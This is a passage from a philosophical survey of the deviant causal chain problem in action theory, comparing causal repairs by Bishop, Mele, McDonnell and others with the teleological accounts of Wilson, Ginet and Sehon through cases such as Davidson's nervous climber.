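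Bishop thought that this clause excludes too much. In his example, someone's artificial nerve has snapped, and a friendly neurophysiologist holds the ends together until somebody can solder them. The chain runs through the friend's intentional action of holding the ends, but the patient moves her own arm, with help. Bishop therefore needed to distinguish the helper from the intruder, and he did so by asking who receives feedback, meaning the signals about how the body is moving that let us correct a movement under way. His final account, which he called a breakthrough, can be set out in four parts. A person performs a basic action (one she does directly, not by doing something else) intentionally if and only if:

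1. she has an intention to do it;
2. her having this intention causes behaviour of the kind the action involves;
3. the mechanism by which it does so is sensitive to the content of the intention;
4. if the mechanism involves feedback, the signals go back to her own central mental processes, if they go to anyone's.

When the neurophysiologist reads the patient's intentions and moves her body, the feedback goes to him, so she isn't acting. The friend who holds the nerve ends doesn't intercept any feedback, so in that case she is acting.

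*Natural Agency, by John Bishop*, a review of Bishop's book, calls this the most sophisticated attempt in the literature and then gives a counterexample. Suppose that the friend has to keep adjusting his grip on the nerve ends, and does so by watching how the patient moves. If feedback about her movements goes to him instead of to her, Bishop's account implies that she isn't acting. Yet nobody would think that she had stopped acting just because surgeons had implanted a device that made the same adjustments automatically, and the friend only does the device's job.

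*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* gives a counterexample of the opposite kind, a case that meets Bishop's conditions but that they should exclude. In this case, the intruding neurophysiologist also passes the feedback on to the patient's brain. Bishop could deny that signals relayed by another person count. But he lets a helper bridge the gap on the way from brain to muscle, and it is hard to see why a helper could not do the same on the way back.

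It is less clear that this patient does not act, because a neurophysiologist who faithfully passes on every intention, and every signal from the muscles, does what healthy nerves do. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* acknowledges that one could count the movement as the patient's own action, but rejects this because "strong intuitions" count against it. Those intuitions are weaker than our intuitions about the climber.

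Perhaps we are bothered that the neurophysiologist decides each time that her arm is to rise, whereas the friend decides only to hold a nerve together, whatever she does with it. We could therefore narrow Peacocke's clause to require that the chain not run through another person's intention that *this movement* occur. This admits the friend, even when he adjusts his grip, and excludes the intruder. It also satisfies Bishop's constraint, because it mentions only what someone intends. But suppose the friend holds the nerve ends only because he longs to see her raise this arm now. The narrower clause implies that his longing stops her from raising it herself, which is hard to believe.

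In another case from the same paper, mirrors and fake images give someone misleading feedback about her own movement, but the movement happens to match her intention. The paper counts this as an accidental match that Bishop's conditions fail to exclude. This objection seems weaker, because Bishop allows that some basic actions involve no feedback at all. If a person can raise her arm intentionally without feedback, it is not obvious that false feedback would prevent her from doing so.

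### Mele's guided movements and Sehon's objections

Alfred Mele's example resembles that of the waiter and his stack of glasses. A philosopher intends to distract his commentator by knocking over a glass of water, but knocks it over because he is nervous. Mele distinguished *proximal* intentions, which are intentions to do something now, from intentions for later. He held that a proximal intention directly causes the behaviour for as long as the intention lasts, leaving no causal gap for a nervous state to fill. Since intentions are realized in the brain, the action begins in the brain, at the start of the chain.

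Sehon attacked this account in a 1997 paper, which also criticized the sensitivity strategy of Bishop and Peacocke. He argued that neither had produced a causal analysis of what it is for behaviour to have a goal. He returned to the matter in a 2005 book. Löhrer's *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen* (2006) reports several of Sehon's objections to Mele.

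One problem is that the deviant chain has no gap either. The philosopher's nervousness is also a state of his nervous system, and impulses run without a break from the intention to the nervousness and on to the hand. A defender of the account therefore has to explain why the nervousness counts as an interruption when the ordinary activity of the motor cortex does not. Mele answered that a physiological state is not part of the action if it makes the agent lose guidance and control of his behaviour. This answer breaks Bishop's constraint unless Mele can explain guidance in causal terms.

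Sehon's second objection concerns a pianist who plays an extremely fast run. Her intention to play it may no longer be affecting her fingers while they move, but she still plays the run intentionally. If an action needs an intention that keeps guiding it in every detail, she doesn't act. A causalist can answer that one intention can set off a whole practised sequence. The pianist intends to play the run, and because of her training she doesn't need a separate intention for each note. That seems right, but it means giving up the requirement that the intention itself keep guiding the movement until it ends.

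Mele then tried to show that guidance could be described physiologically. He imagined a species of agents whose wiring he could stipulate. When one of them forms a proximal intention, the motor cortex sends the appropriate muscles signals that carry instructions for a particular movement. Nervousness carries no such instructions. Any outside interference with the normal process of guidance shuts down the motor control system, so the agent doesn't move.

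Keil lists the ways in which, according to Mele, a climber might fail to let go intentionally even after forming a proximal intention to do so:

- The intention never leads to any motor signals.
- The signals set out but do not reach the muscles. They unnerve him, and the intention is quickly extinguished.
- The intention survives, but nervousness temporarily robs him of control over his hands.
- The signals arrive and his fingers start to move. This unnerves him, and his grip gives way.

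The last of these is the climber whose nerve fails at the last moment. Mele says the final slipping of his fingers is not a "direct ballistic continuation" of the movement that the signals began, in the way that the flight of a ball continues a throw. So the man does not perform the action of dropping his partner in any of the four versions. The climber is not a counterexample for the imaginary agents, because an unnerved climber of that species would either not move or at least not perform that action. Mele left open whether human beings are built this way.

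Sehon objected to the word "normal". If a normal process is one that produces goal-directed behaviour, the account is circular. If it is the process that usually occurs, the account may give the wrong result. On a sufficiently terrifying cliff, most climbers who thought of letting go might lose their grip from nerves, and that would then be the normal way of dropping a companion. Mele can avoid this objection for his imaginary agents by describing their wiring without using the word "normal", but to do the same for human beings he would need to know how they are wired.

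George Wilson pointed out that nervousness does not always spoil an action. Löhrer gives the examples of athletes who need the excitement of a competition to perform at their best, and choir singers who need the tension of a concert to stay in tune. Nervousness is part of why they perform as they do, but they still act intentionally. This does not seem to damage Mele's account much, because the singer's motor system still sends detailed instructions to her throat and nervousness only helps it to send them well, whereas the climber's nervousness takes the place of any instructions.

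In Mele's imaginary species, a purely physical condition would correctly separate action from mere movement, though causalism's critics sometimes write as if no causal condition could. An anti-causalist may reply that Mele simply stipulated that the species' goal-directed movements are always preceded by a certain kind of signal. It does not follow that being goal-directed *consists in* being preceded by that signal, just as having a heart isn't having a kidney, even if all creatures with hearts might have kidneys too. This is a fair reply to a causalist who wants a reduction. Mele has continued to defend causalism on this point, and his chapter on causal deviance opens the first part of *Explanation in Action Theory and Historiography* (Schumann 2019), a volume on causal and teleological approaches.

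### Reliability and proportion

Another family of proposals concerns the reliability of the causal route from intention to movement. Aguilar (2012), in *Basic causal deviance, action repertoires, and reliability*, ties this reliability to the agent's repertoire of actions. Carl Ginet and Christoph Lumer also speak of mechanisms that are reliable or that sufficiently ensure a match between intention and movement. Roughly, such a condition requires the movement to result from a process that reliably turns the agent's intentions into the movements intended. Losing one's nerve is not such a process, so if it occasionally produces just what someone intended, that is luck. Sosa (2015), in *On Metaphysical Analysis*, takes a related view of knowledge as belief that is correct through competence rather than luck, and offers a single solution to deviance in action, perception and knowledge.

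Requiring reliability rules out the climber and keeps to Bishop's constraint, provided that we can define a repertoire without mentioning action. But a woman recovering from a stroke may manage to close her hand only once in ten attempts, yet when it closes, she has closed it. The neurophysiologist who reads intentions may be perfectly reliable. We also have to decide how finely to describe the process. "Being unnerved" is an unreliable way of carrying out intentions in general, but "being unnerved, on a rope, by the thought of letting go" may be a very reliable way of letting go. A defender can insist on the broader description, because a repertoire is meant to cover many intentions. The condition is then close to sensitivity, which also depends on how the agent's other intentions would have turned out.

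McDonnell, in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, looks for the fault in the causal claim itself. He takes from Stephen Yablo the idea that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, meaning that it should include everything the effect needed and nothing more. Yablo's example is Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. She pecks at a scarlet triangle. It would be misleading to say that she pecked because the triangle was scarlet, since she would also have pecked at a crimson one. The proportional cause is that the triangle was red.

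McDonnell then argues that the thought of deliberately harming someone unnerved the climber, rather than the thought of ropes and grips as such. Any thought of deliberately harming someone would have had the same effect, so the proportional cause of the slipping is a thought with the more general content "harming someone". That content does not match the movement in the way the counterexample needs. The climber seemed to be moved by his wish to loosen his hold only because we described the cause too specifically.

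McDonnell recognizes the difficulty that disproportionate causal claims are often true. Drinking hemlock caused Socrates' death, although other poisons would have killed him too. If proportionality is only a rule about which causal claims are informative, the climber's wish did cause his hand to slip, and the counterexample stands. McDonnell answers that a causalist does not have to settle this, because she can add to her theory a requirement that the causal connection be proportional.

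Even with the clause, a small change in the story brings the problem back. Suppose the climber once lost a friend by letting a rope slip. Other thoughts of harming people leave him steady, but the thought of loosening his hold on a rope makes his hand go limp. The effect now requires that specific content, so the cause is proportional, but he still doesn't let go intentionally. Sensitivity does exclude this case, because a wish to let out one metre, or to pull the rope in, would not have produced the corresponding movement. A causalist who needs sensitivity for this case has little further use for proportionality.

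### The results side by side

| Condition | What it excludes | What still causes trouble | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever science finds to be the characteristic route (Goldman, Armstrong) | Nothing yet | Deviant chains may have no physiological feature in common | Wait for the physiology |
| No event between attitude and movement (Brand) | The unnerved climber | Excludes people who act after a short delay | None that keeps the condition strict |
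| The intention works throughout, by its content (Searle) | A movement that an earlier, abandoned intention set off | Lets through the climber whose persisting intention unnerves him | Say how the content must work, as sensitivity does |
| Sensitivity to content (Peacocke, Bishop) | The climber in all his usual versions | Lets through the neurophysiologist who reads intentions | Exclude other people's intentions, or route feedback to the agent |
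| Sensitivity with feedback to the agent (Bishop) | The neurophysiologist who keeps the feedback | Lets through one who relays it, and excludes the patient whose friend adjusts the nerve ends | Accept that the patient acts when everything passes through faithfully |
| Movement by specific motor signals (Mele) | The climber, including the one whose nerve fails late | True by stipulation of imaginary agents | Find out whether human beings are similar |
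| Reliable process | The climber, if we describe the process broadly | Excludes the stroke patient and lets through a reliable neurophysiologist | Judge reliability over the whole repertoire |
| Proportional cause | The climber whom any thought of harm would unnerve | Lets through the climber whom only thoughts of loosening a rope unnerve | Add sensitivity |

### Which repairs are still standing

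Sensitivity has held up best among the conditions that we can apply now. It handles all the usual versions of the climber case correctly without using a notion of control. It needs a limit on the range of intentions and a clause about second agents, and nobody has found a clause that satisfies everyone. Mele's account still stands as a description of how agents *could* be made. Nobody has yet shown whether the appeal to science will succeed. Brand's condition is too strict, and whatever is right in the demands for continuous efficacy, reliability and proportion seems to reduce to the requirement that the movement depend on what the agent intends.

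The record of failed proposals looks more like slow progress than like the "global breakdown in the whole project of reduction" that George Wilson sees in it. Davidson's nervous climber was a counterexample to the early proposals. The objections to Bishop involve neurophysiologists who relay signals between a stranger's brain and her muscles, and people are not sure what to think about some of these cases. Causalists do adjust each condition to fit a verdict about who was acting that they reached without using the condition, and this gives the anti-causalist some encouragement. But nearly every definition starts out this way, since we have to test it against cases that we already know how to classify.

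A similar problem arises for perception, where few would draw Wilson's conclusion. McDonnell recounts Peacocke's case of a man standing among redwoods under the influence of a hallucinogen. The scent of the trees gives him a vivid image of redwoods that happens to match the scene exactly. The trees caused his image, but he doesn't see them. Philosophers have found it hard to say what kind of causation seeing requires, but most still believe that we see a tree only if it affects us.

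Repeated failures to analyze "the right way" are a reason to expect more failures, but they cannot show that no analysis exists. Showing that would take a general argument like Davidson's. The failures also don't show that causation is the source of the trouble. *Reasons and Action Explanation* argues that any theory of action, causal or not, faces the problem of explaining how an agent's reasons guide her.

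All of these repairs concern the step from intention to movement, so even if they succeeded completely, they would not help when the earlier step, from reasons to intention, goes wrong. Suppose a woman wants to leave her job and believes insulting her boss would get her dismissed. The thought of leaving makes her so irritable that, when he interrupts her, she decides to insult him, and does. The insult is intentional. It is sensitive to her intention, her motor signals are normal, and her wish to leave both gave her a reason for it and helped to cause it. But she insulted him because he interrupted her, not in order to lose her job.

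## Judging by what the agent meant by the movement: Wilson and Ginet

The woman who insulted her boss did not do it *in order to* lose her job, and that purpose is what her case is missing. In *The Intentionality of Human Action* (1989), George Wilson takes the words "in order to" as the answer to Davidson's challenge. On his view, when we give the reason for which someone acted, we say what she was aiming at, and we need not add that anything caused her to act.

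### Objectives and plans

Wilson, like Davidson, starts from a desire and a belief, but he gives them a different role. Wilson sketches the account in three steps in a passage that Barry quotes.

1. If a man wants something, getting it becomes a *potential objective* for him, which he regards as possible and to some degree desirable.
2. If he believes that by doing a certain thing he will or might get it, he also has a *potential plan*, or part of one.
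3. If he then does that thing because he has this want and this belief, he acts in order to reach the objective by following the plan.

Larry wanted both a haircut and a cream soda, and he had a potential plan for getting each. The same trip to Gus's shop fitted both plans. He went for the haircut. On Wilson's view, this means that he directed the trip at getting a haircut, not at getting a soda.

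The third step contains the word "because", which Davidson had asked his opponents to explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilson holds that when we say someone acted because he wanted a certain result, we mention the desire to indicate the goal at which he directed his action, not to name a cause. He does not mean "because" to add a further element to the account.

### An intention about this very movement

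Speaks (2004), in *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism*, lists several statements that Wilson treats as more or less equivalent: a person does A in order to do B, she does A for the purpose of doing B, in doing A she intends to do B, and she does A with the intention of doing B. On Speaks's reading, Wilson holds that a person acts intentionally when there is something she intends her action to achieve.

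This intention is about one particular movement. A climber may intend to let out some rope in the next minute, and many different movements would carry out that intention. Once he is letting out rope, he can also mean *this* movement of his hand to lower his companion. Philosophers call attitudes of the second kind *de re*, Latin for "about the thing".

Speaks thinks Wilson's answer to Davidson depends largely on this feature. The beliefs in Davidson's theory are about kinds of action. Larry believes that going to Gus's is a way to get a haircut, and he could believe this without ever going. So something has to connect his general belief with the particular trip, and Davidson uses causation to do this. But if Larry intends *this trip* to get him a haircut, his intention is already about the trip, and a cause may not be needed to connect them.

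An attitude about a particular movement is still not enough to make the movement intentional. Suppose a climber feels his hand slipping and thinks, with relief, "Let this rid me of him." He is thinking about that very movement and welcomes it, but his hand is only slipping. Wilson therefore requires that the agent consciously *direct* the movement at the objective. Speaks points out that this makes the intention irreducible to any other attitude, since wishing, believing and hoping do not include directing.

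Speaks also doubts that whenever people act intentionally, they do so in order to achieve something, since they do some things for their own sake. He suggests that Wilson could reply that the intention is about the particular action. Someone who hums for the pleasure of humming may intend the sounds he is making to be a certain tune. It is harder to find such an intention in a man who kicks a door in a rage.

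### Ginet's condition

Carl Ginet came to a similar view from a problem about free will. He held that nothing causally determines a free action, and he wanted to show that reasons can still explain one. In *On Action* (1990), he argued that a person did A *in order to* do B if, while doing A, she intended by that action to do B. This condition is sufficient whether or not the intention caused the action.

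Suppose Larry, on his way to Gus's, intends by this trip to get a haircut. On Ginet's condition, he is going there in order to get one. If he does not also intend by the trip to get the cream soda, the condition does not count the soda as a reason for which he went. This answers Davidson's challenge without mentioning causes. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational*, thinks Ginet's answer also assumes less than Wilson's, since Wilson supposes that behaviour can have a goal in a sense that nobody can explain in terms of causes. Ginet is also less opposed to causalism than Wilson is, because he is willing to consider it for actions that are not free.

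Ginet's condition has trouble with people who are wrong about their own reasons. Capraru recounts an example of Megan Fritts's in which a woman buys eggs, planning to make omelettes and sincerely believing that this is why she is buying them, but is actually there because she has a crush on the person who runs the stall. She still seems to intend, by buying the eggs, to make omelettes, so the condition implies that she bought them for that reason.

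Ginet could reject Fritts's description of the case and say that she had both reasons. Or he could say that she is mistaken about what she intends by the purchase, but then something other than her own sincere view must settle what she intends. A causalist can explain the case simply by saying that the plan for omelettes had no influence on her that morning. Wilson can say that she directed the purchase only at seeing the stallholder, but he can offer no more basic fact that makes this so. In *Because She Wanted To*, Clarke argues that Ginet's defence of his view does not deal with its main difficulties. Ginet published a further defence in 2016.

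### What they say about the climber

On Wilson's account, Davidson's climber had a potential objective, getting rid of the weight, and a potential plan, loosening his hold. But he did not direct the loosening of his hand at anything, so the objective stayed potential. A climber who thinks it over and lets go directs the loosening of his hand at getting rid of the weight. Wilson's account therefore gives the right verdict on both climbers.

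He can also deal with the climber who first forms the intention to let go and is then unnerved by it. The climber intended *some* opening of his hand to occur at that moment, but it does not follow that he intended anything by the opening that did occur, which he did not direct. The man who welcomes the slipping of his hand fails the test for the same reason.

Ginet's condition does not apply to the climber, because it explains an action, and the climber's slip was not one. His verdict on the case therefore depends on what he counts as an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among those who think that when a person moves his body, his trying to move it sets off and sustains the movement, and that the trying is itself an action. The nervous climber never tried to open his hand. The case of the man whose fingers have begun to open when his nerve fails is less clear. He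 did try, in order to be rid of his companion, so Ginet's condition correctly explains his trying, but it does not settle whether he dropped his companion intentionally.

Both accounts also cover quick or unplanned actions, since neither requires the agent to deliberate. Movements that people don't notice are harder to account for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is someone whose fingers idly let go of a sweet wrapper. The movement has a goal, but if directing has to be conscious, the movement isn't intentional in Wilson's sense. That seems acceptable, since we could call the movement purposeful without saying that the person had a reason for it.

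Wilson gets these verdicts by using a notion very close to the one in question. Where Davidson says that the climber did not let go on purpose, Wilson says that he did not direct his hand's opening at getting rid of the weight. This would break Bishop's constraint if Wilson were offering a reduction, but he isn't. Still, an onlooker who didn't know whether the climber let go or slipped would learn from Wilson what the question is, but not how to answer it.

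### Why Wilson expects every repair to fail

Wilson takes the repeated failure to repair the causal theory as a sign of a "global breakdown" in the attempt to reduce goals to causes. He also describes cases in which the intention leads to the movement in the normal way, so a better account of that step would not help.

Norbert has ended an affair and promised his wife not to contact his mistress. Sitting alone, with a telephone across the room, he gradually comes to intend to call the mistress, without ever deciding to. He is ashamed of this and decides to call his psychiatrist, who might help him give up the intention. So he walks to the phone.

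Norbert's wish to call his mistress gave him a reason to walk to the phone, and it helped to cause the walk by leading to the intention that alarmed him. He was in full control of his steps, but he did not walk to the phone in order to call his mistress. Wilson says that the wish is among the reasons *why* Norbert walked to the phone, but not among the reasons *for which* he did so. Davidson had asked what makes a reason someone merely has into the reason why he acted, whereas Wilson asks what makes a reason why someone acted into a reason for which he acted. Causation alone cannot be the answer to Wilson's question, because Norbert's wish helped to cause his walk without being a reason for which he walked.

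A causalist can reply that Norbert's wish gave him a reason to walk to the phone but did not move him in that role. His alarm at where the wish was leading moved him. So the causalist could require that a reason cause the intention *by* favouring what the agent comes to intend. Brewer makes a similar point about the climber, whose letting go does not depend on her reasons in the right way because it is causally irrelevant that they are reasons for letting go. The causalist's requirement gives the right answer about Norbert and about the woman who insulted her boss.

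It also gives the causalist the new task of explaining how the *content* of a desire or belief can matter to what it causes. In an example from Fred Dretske, a soprano sings an aria and shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass breaks because of the sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to raise the problem, and concludes that nobody has a very good theory of this.

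Wilson has conceded that causalists can adjust their accounts in so many ways that no set of counterexamples will settle the matter. His claim of a global breakdown is therefore best read as a prediction, which one successful repair would refute. The cases of Norbert and the climber give the prediction some support, since in both the causal conditions leave out what the movement was for.

### Does "directing" hide a cause?

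Most causalists accept that people direct their movements at goals, and add that a movement has a certain goal just when the agent had that goal and it caused the movement in the right way. If that is what "directing" means, Wilson's answer to Davidson's challenge still relies on causation. Wilson replies that this objection assumes the reduction he rejects. He is right that causalists can't simply assume it, but we may still ask whether anyone could direct a movement if her aims had no effect on it.

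Barry thinks not. He argues that a person who acts intentionally has a kind of control that includes being able to adjust her behaviour when things depart from her plan. A climber who means to lower his companion gently will tighten his grip if the rope starts to run too fast. It is hard to see how his aim could help him do this if it had no effect on his hand. Barry offers this as a challenge to anti-causalists, and says he has not proved that they can't meet it.

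The challenge is serious for someone who denies that reasons are causes. Wilson does not go that far. Capraru notes that Wilson's 1989 book already hinted that reasons might cause the actions they explain, and Wilson later took seriously what he calls the "composite view", which he credits to Abraham Roth. On this view, an explanation by reasons both cites a cause and says what the action was for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it with the way organisms regulate themselves, where the need for a substance may trigger an activity whose goal is to meet that need. Wilson accepts that the composite view is coherent but sees no good argument for its causal half. His main claim is that "in order to" does not *mean* anything about causes.

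Wilson supports this with a comparison from biology. Smith's blood is clotting because his body needs protection from nearby germs. This explanation gives the purpose of the clotting, and Wilson thinks it implies nothing about what made the blood clot, which is a matter for chemists. Capraru's discussion of biology suggests a reply. Biologists also ask why so many traits serve the organisms that have them, rather than treating this as a basic fact, and natural selection gives a causal answer. Similarly, we may want to know why people's actions so often serve their aims.

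Wilson calls it a fundamental fact about agency that a person will not even try to perform an act unless he has some objective he thinks it might promote. Capraru answers that we must also explain why someone with strong reasons for doing something else would probably have done that instead. This is not true by definition, since people procrastinate, and it often has an ordinary explanation. For example, someone short of sleep eats a whole meringue pie that he meant to share with his dinner guests, but eats sensibly the next day after he has slept. If sleep can explain why his behaviour fits his reasons better on the second day, that fit is not a basic fact.

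So I think Barry and Capraru give good grounds for believing that people's aims affect what they do. This is compatible with Wilson's claim about what "in order to" means, but an anti-causalist then has to say how the two are related, and Wilson leaves this mostly open.

Directing a movement, though, takes more than causing and guiding it by an intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman whose left arm is paralysed and who pushes it along a path with her right. Her intention starts the left arm's movement and guides it all the way, but she performs only the movement of her right arm. This is a problem for Wilson too, because she means the movement of her left arm to bring it to a certain place, and in one sense she directs it there. He needs a narrower sense in which she directs only her right arm, and that sense seems no easier to explain than the causal theorist's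 "the right way".

### When the shot goes astray

The gunman who stampeded the pigs directed his shot at killing his victim, and the victim died as a result. If these facts are enough for killing someone intentionally, Wilson's account faces the same counterexample as the causal theory. Speaks mentions such cases as possible counterexamples to Wilson's account.

But "he fired in order to kill" and "he killed intentionally" are different statements. The first is true of the gunman and explains why he fired, while the second is doubtful. Ginet's condition concerns statements of the first kind, so the pigs are not a counterexample to it. To deal with the second kind, Wilson could add a condition suggested in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requiring the agent to succeed in a way that sufficiently matches the plan on which he acted. Wilson's account already includes plans. He can also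 accept that the shot caused the death, because the dispute is only about how reasons explain what people do.

### Barry's argument that everyone has the problem

Barry argues that deviance is as much a problem for anti-causalists as for causalists. He says that *teleological deviance* occurs when a person's goals explain the result she intended, but not in the way that acting intentionally requires. In one of his examples, Robyn intends to wave her hand to get her cat off the windowsill. The cat can be violent, and the thought of waving at it makes her hand shake. The cat sees the shaking hand and jumps down.

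His general argument is that a person who intends to do something has a goal, so if her intention causes her behaviour, her goal explains it. If the intention causes the behaviour in the wrong way, the goal explains it in the wrong way. Every case of causal deviance is therefore also a case of teleological deviance.

Wilson can deny that whenever an agent's goal explains her behaviour, the behaviour has a teleological explanation. Robyn's goal of moving the cat helps to explain why her hand shook, because it led to the thought that unnerved her. But it explains the shaking only as a cause. Her hand did not shake *in order to* move the cat, and she did not direct the shaking at anything. On Wilson's understanding, the shaking therefore has no teleological explanation, so the case is not an example of one going wrong.

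Barry concedes that Robyn's case is arguably no problem for Wilson and Ginet, since it is far from clear that she intended anything by that movement. He therefore constructs two cases in which the agent does have the kind of intention they require.

In Bad Date, Marti has decided to stop seeing Evan, a powerful hypnotist. He makes her want to impress him and believe that only buying hockey tickets will do it. She forms the intention to buy some, and as she puts her money on the counter, she intends that movement to impress him. Barry says that Marti surely does not act intentionally, and he draws on Mele's view that we have to consider how she came to have her intention as well as what she intends.

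I doubt this verdict. Marti knows what she is buying and why, and if the first shop had sold out, she would presumably have tried another. Evan has tampered with what she wants, which is a good reason to say that she does not act freely and that we should not blame her for wasting her money. But Barry leaves open whether acting freely and acting intentionally require the same kind of control. If they don't, Marti may lack only the kind needed for acting freely. The case also doesn't favour causalism. Marti's intention causes her hand to move in the ordinary way, so she satisfies sensitivity and the other conditions on that step. A causalist who agrees with Barry about her would need a further condition on where a person's desires come from.

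In Bad Shot, Andy is a terrible basketball player who thinks he is good at free throws. He throws the ball wildly, intending by that very movement to score. The ball veers right, and an onlooker laughs so hard that he falls against a switch, turning on a fan that blows the ball into the hoop. Andy clearly did not score intentionally, and Barry concludes that Wilson's and Ginet's conditions are not sufficient.

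As with the gunman, this confuses two statements, that Andy threw the ball in order to score and that he scored intentionally. The first is true, and it is all that Ginet's condition implies. For the second, we can also require that he succeed by using the relevant skill and without too much luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a condition of this kind because of a case of Mele's, in which a man enters a lottery in order to win it, imagining that he can control which ticket will win, and he does win. Andy does not meet this condition, because he has little or no skill and owes his success to the fan.

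Causalists can add the same condition, and they need it just as much. Barry is therefore right about non-basic deviance. Both sides have the same problem there and can use the same remedies, so cases like the gunman's do not support Wilson against Davidson.

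## Judging by what the behaviour was aimed at: Sehon's criteria

Scott Sehon agrees with Wilson that we explain an action by its goal, and he adds a procedure, missing from Wilson, for working out what the goal was. In *Teleological Realism* (2005), he argues that an explanation by reasons cites the purpose of the behaviour rather than an earlier state that caused it. On this view, a physiologist and a friend who explain the same movement are answering different questions. Sehon defended the view again in *Free Will and Action Explanation* (2016), where he used it to argue that determinism does not threaten freedom. As Metapsychology's review of the book notes, he does not deny that our actions have causes, only that we cite those causes when we give someone's reason.

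### How an interpreter finds the goal

Sehon (2008), in *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom*, describes a girl, Josephine, who is running outside to play when her father calls that she needs shoes and that they are upstairs. She goes upstairs. We conclude that she went to get her shoes, though her behaviour is also compatible with her going upstairs to get to France or to become Pope, if we credit her with strange enough beliefs.

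Sehon compares this with how we reject Bertrand Russell's hypothesis that the universe popped into existence five minutes ago, complete with false memories and fossils. The hypothesis fits every observation, but it leaves an enormous number of coincidences unexplained, and it is unreasonable to believe a theory that leaves far more mysteries than its rival. We follow a further rule with agents, that it is unreasonable to believe whichever of two theories makes a person significantly less rational. Sehon takes this rule loosely from Davidson's account of how we assign beliefs and desires, but leaves out Davidson's claim that the reasons we find in this way are causes.

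In the 2016 book, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sehon judges a proposed goal by three considerations:

1. *Appropriateness.* The behaviour is a suitable way for the agent to reach the goal, given her circumstances, what she believes and her other attitudes.
2. *Value.* The goal is worth something to her.
3. *Counterfactuals.* Her behaviour would have followed the goal in slightly different circumstances. Other things being equal, if reaching the goal had required her to do something else, she would have done that.

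Josephine's behaviour easily meets the criteria. Going upstairs was a good way to get her shoes, she needed them in order to play, and if she had thought they were in the kitchen she would have gone there. If she came down barefoot with a favourite toy and said she never heard her father, we would change our minds about why she went up, but we would still be looking for the goal that makes the best sense of her behaviour.

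In *Teleological Realism* Sehon put the first two considerations more strongly, saying that we should look for the goal to which the behaviour is *optimally* appropriate and for the *most* valuable goal it could serve. Walden, in a review of the book, applies this to Telemachus, whose father is missing and who travels to Sparta because Menelaus may have news of him there. The journey would also give Telemachus a break from the palace and a good feast, but finding his father matters more to him than either, so we take that to be his goal.

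These principles could badly mislead us if we applied them to one movement at a time. In an example from Löhrer (2016), in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, Sally is about to submit a philosophy paper when she presses a key on her laptop and deletes the file. Pressing that key was an excellent way to delete the file, and deleting it might be the most valuable thing she could have achieved by pressing it. But people who know Sally know that she cared about the paper and does not act rashly, so it makes better sense to suppose that she thought the key would save the file. The interpreter therefore has to ask what makes the whole person reasonable. Löhrer adds that the resulting theory should be simple and not force us to revise much of what we already believed about her.

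### The two climbers

Loosening his hold was a suitable way for Davidson's climber to get rid of the weight and the danger, and he wanted to be rid of them, so the goal passes the tests of appropriateness and value. It passes even if he valued his companion's life more. If that disqualified the goal, it would also disqualify it for a climber who drops his companion on purpose, and people do sometimes do terrible things to save themselves. The two climbers have the same beliefs and wants, and the same movement would serve them equally well, so we can tell them apart only by the counterfactuals.

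Sehon's own examples of movements that are not actions are a little different. He blushes when someone tells an embarrassing story about him, and even if turning red happened to serve some purpose of his, he would still have blushed if it had served none. A woman struck by lightning might happen to feel an urge to collapse just beforehand, but she would have collapsed whatever she valued. Sehon contrasts her with a drug addict, whom he counts as only minimally free but who would not take the drug if his urge disappeared.

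This comparison puts the nervous climber in the same group as the addict. His wish to be rid of the weight unnerved him, and without it his hand would not have slipped. We can exclude him only by asking what he would have done if the same goal had required different behaviour. Suppose, for example, that he had to squeeze a catch to release the rope.

| If this had been different | A climber who lets go on purpose | A climber who loses his grip |
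|---|---|---|
| He did not want to be rid of the weight | He would have held on | He would have held on |
| He had to squeeze a catch to release the rope | He would have squeezed it | His hand would have gone limp, and the catch would have stayed shut |
| He would fall too unless he first clipped himself to the rock | He would have clipped himself on and then let go | His hand would have slipped at once |
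| He noticed at the last moment that the rope was tied to his own belt | He would have kept hold of it | His hand was already shaking and would have slipped anyway |

The two men differ in every row below the first. The same answers apply to the climber who forms an intention to let go and is then unnerved by it, since his hand would not have squeezed the catch either.

Sehon's test is very close to the sensitivity condition of Peacocke and Bishop, except that it varies what the goal requires instead of what the agent intends. The two usually give the same verdict, since a man who has to squeeze a catch to reach his goal will intend to squeeze it. So Sehon's test is about as good as the best causal repair at telling whether the climber acted, and for much the same reason. A causalist can accept every row of the table.

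The qualification "other things being equal" is important here. A man who would open his hand to drop his companion might be unwilling to cut the rope with a knife, though it would achieve the same thing, because cutting takes longer, is harder to pass off as an accident and feels more like killing. His unwillingness would not show that he had some other goal. The alternative we imagine must therefore have no greater drawbacks for him than what he actually did, so it is better to imagine a catch he could release than a knife.

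A harder case is a climber who is determined to drop his companion and whose hand slips from nerves a second before he would have opened it. If he had needed to squeeze a catch to drop the man, his hand would have gone limp, and he would then have steadied himself and squeezed. So he would have squeezed if dropping the man had required it, yet his hand slipped and he did not let go. Sehon can deal with this by asking whether the particular movement he wants to explain would, at that moment, have been a squeeze. But he has to choose his counterfactuals with some care, and Löhrer had complained in 2006 that teleologists have difficulties with counterfactual situations.

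Sehon also holds that being directed at a goal comes in degrees, because a movement can make more or less sense given what the agent wants. This fits some cases better than a yes-or-no answer. A climber may feel his grip slipping and not try very hard to hold on. He would have tried harder if he had cared more about the man below, so what his hand did depended partly on what he valued. The unnerved climber is not an intermediate case, since no effort of his could have kept his hand closed.

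### From deviance to irreducibility

Sehon uses deviant chains to argue against reducing explanation by goals in general to explanation by causes. In the simplest form of this reduction, as Löhrer states it, someone does something in order to reach a goal if and only if her desire for the goal, and her belief that doing this will achieve it, cause her to do it. Sehon's argument can be reconstructed as follows.

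1. If explaining behaviour by its goal is a kind of causal explanation, then there is a condition, stated wholly in causal terms, that all and only goal-directed behaviour meets.
2. Having a matching desire and belief as its cause is not that condition, since the slipping of the climber's hand meets it and was not directed at any goal.
3. So the causalist must require that the desire and belief cause the behaviour *in the right way*, and must say in causal terms what that way is.
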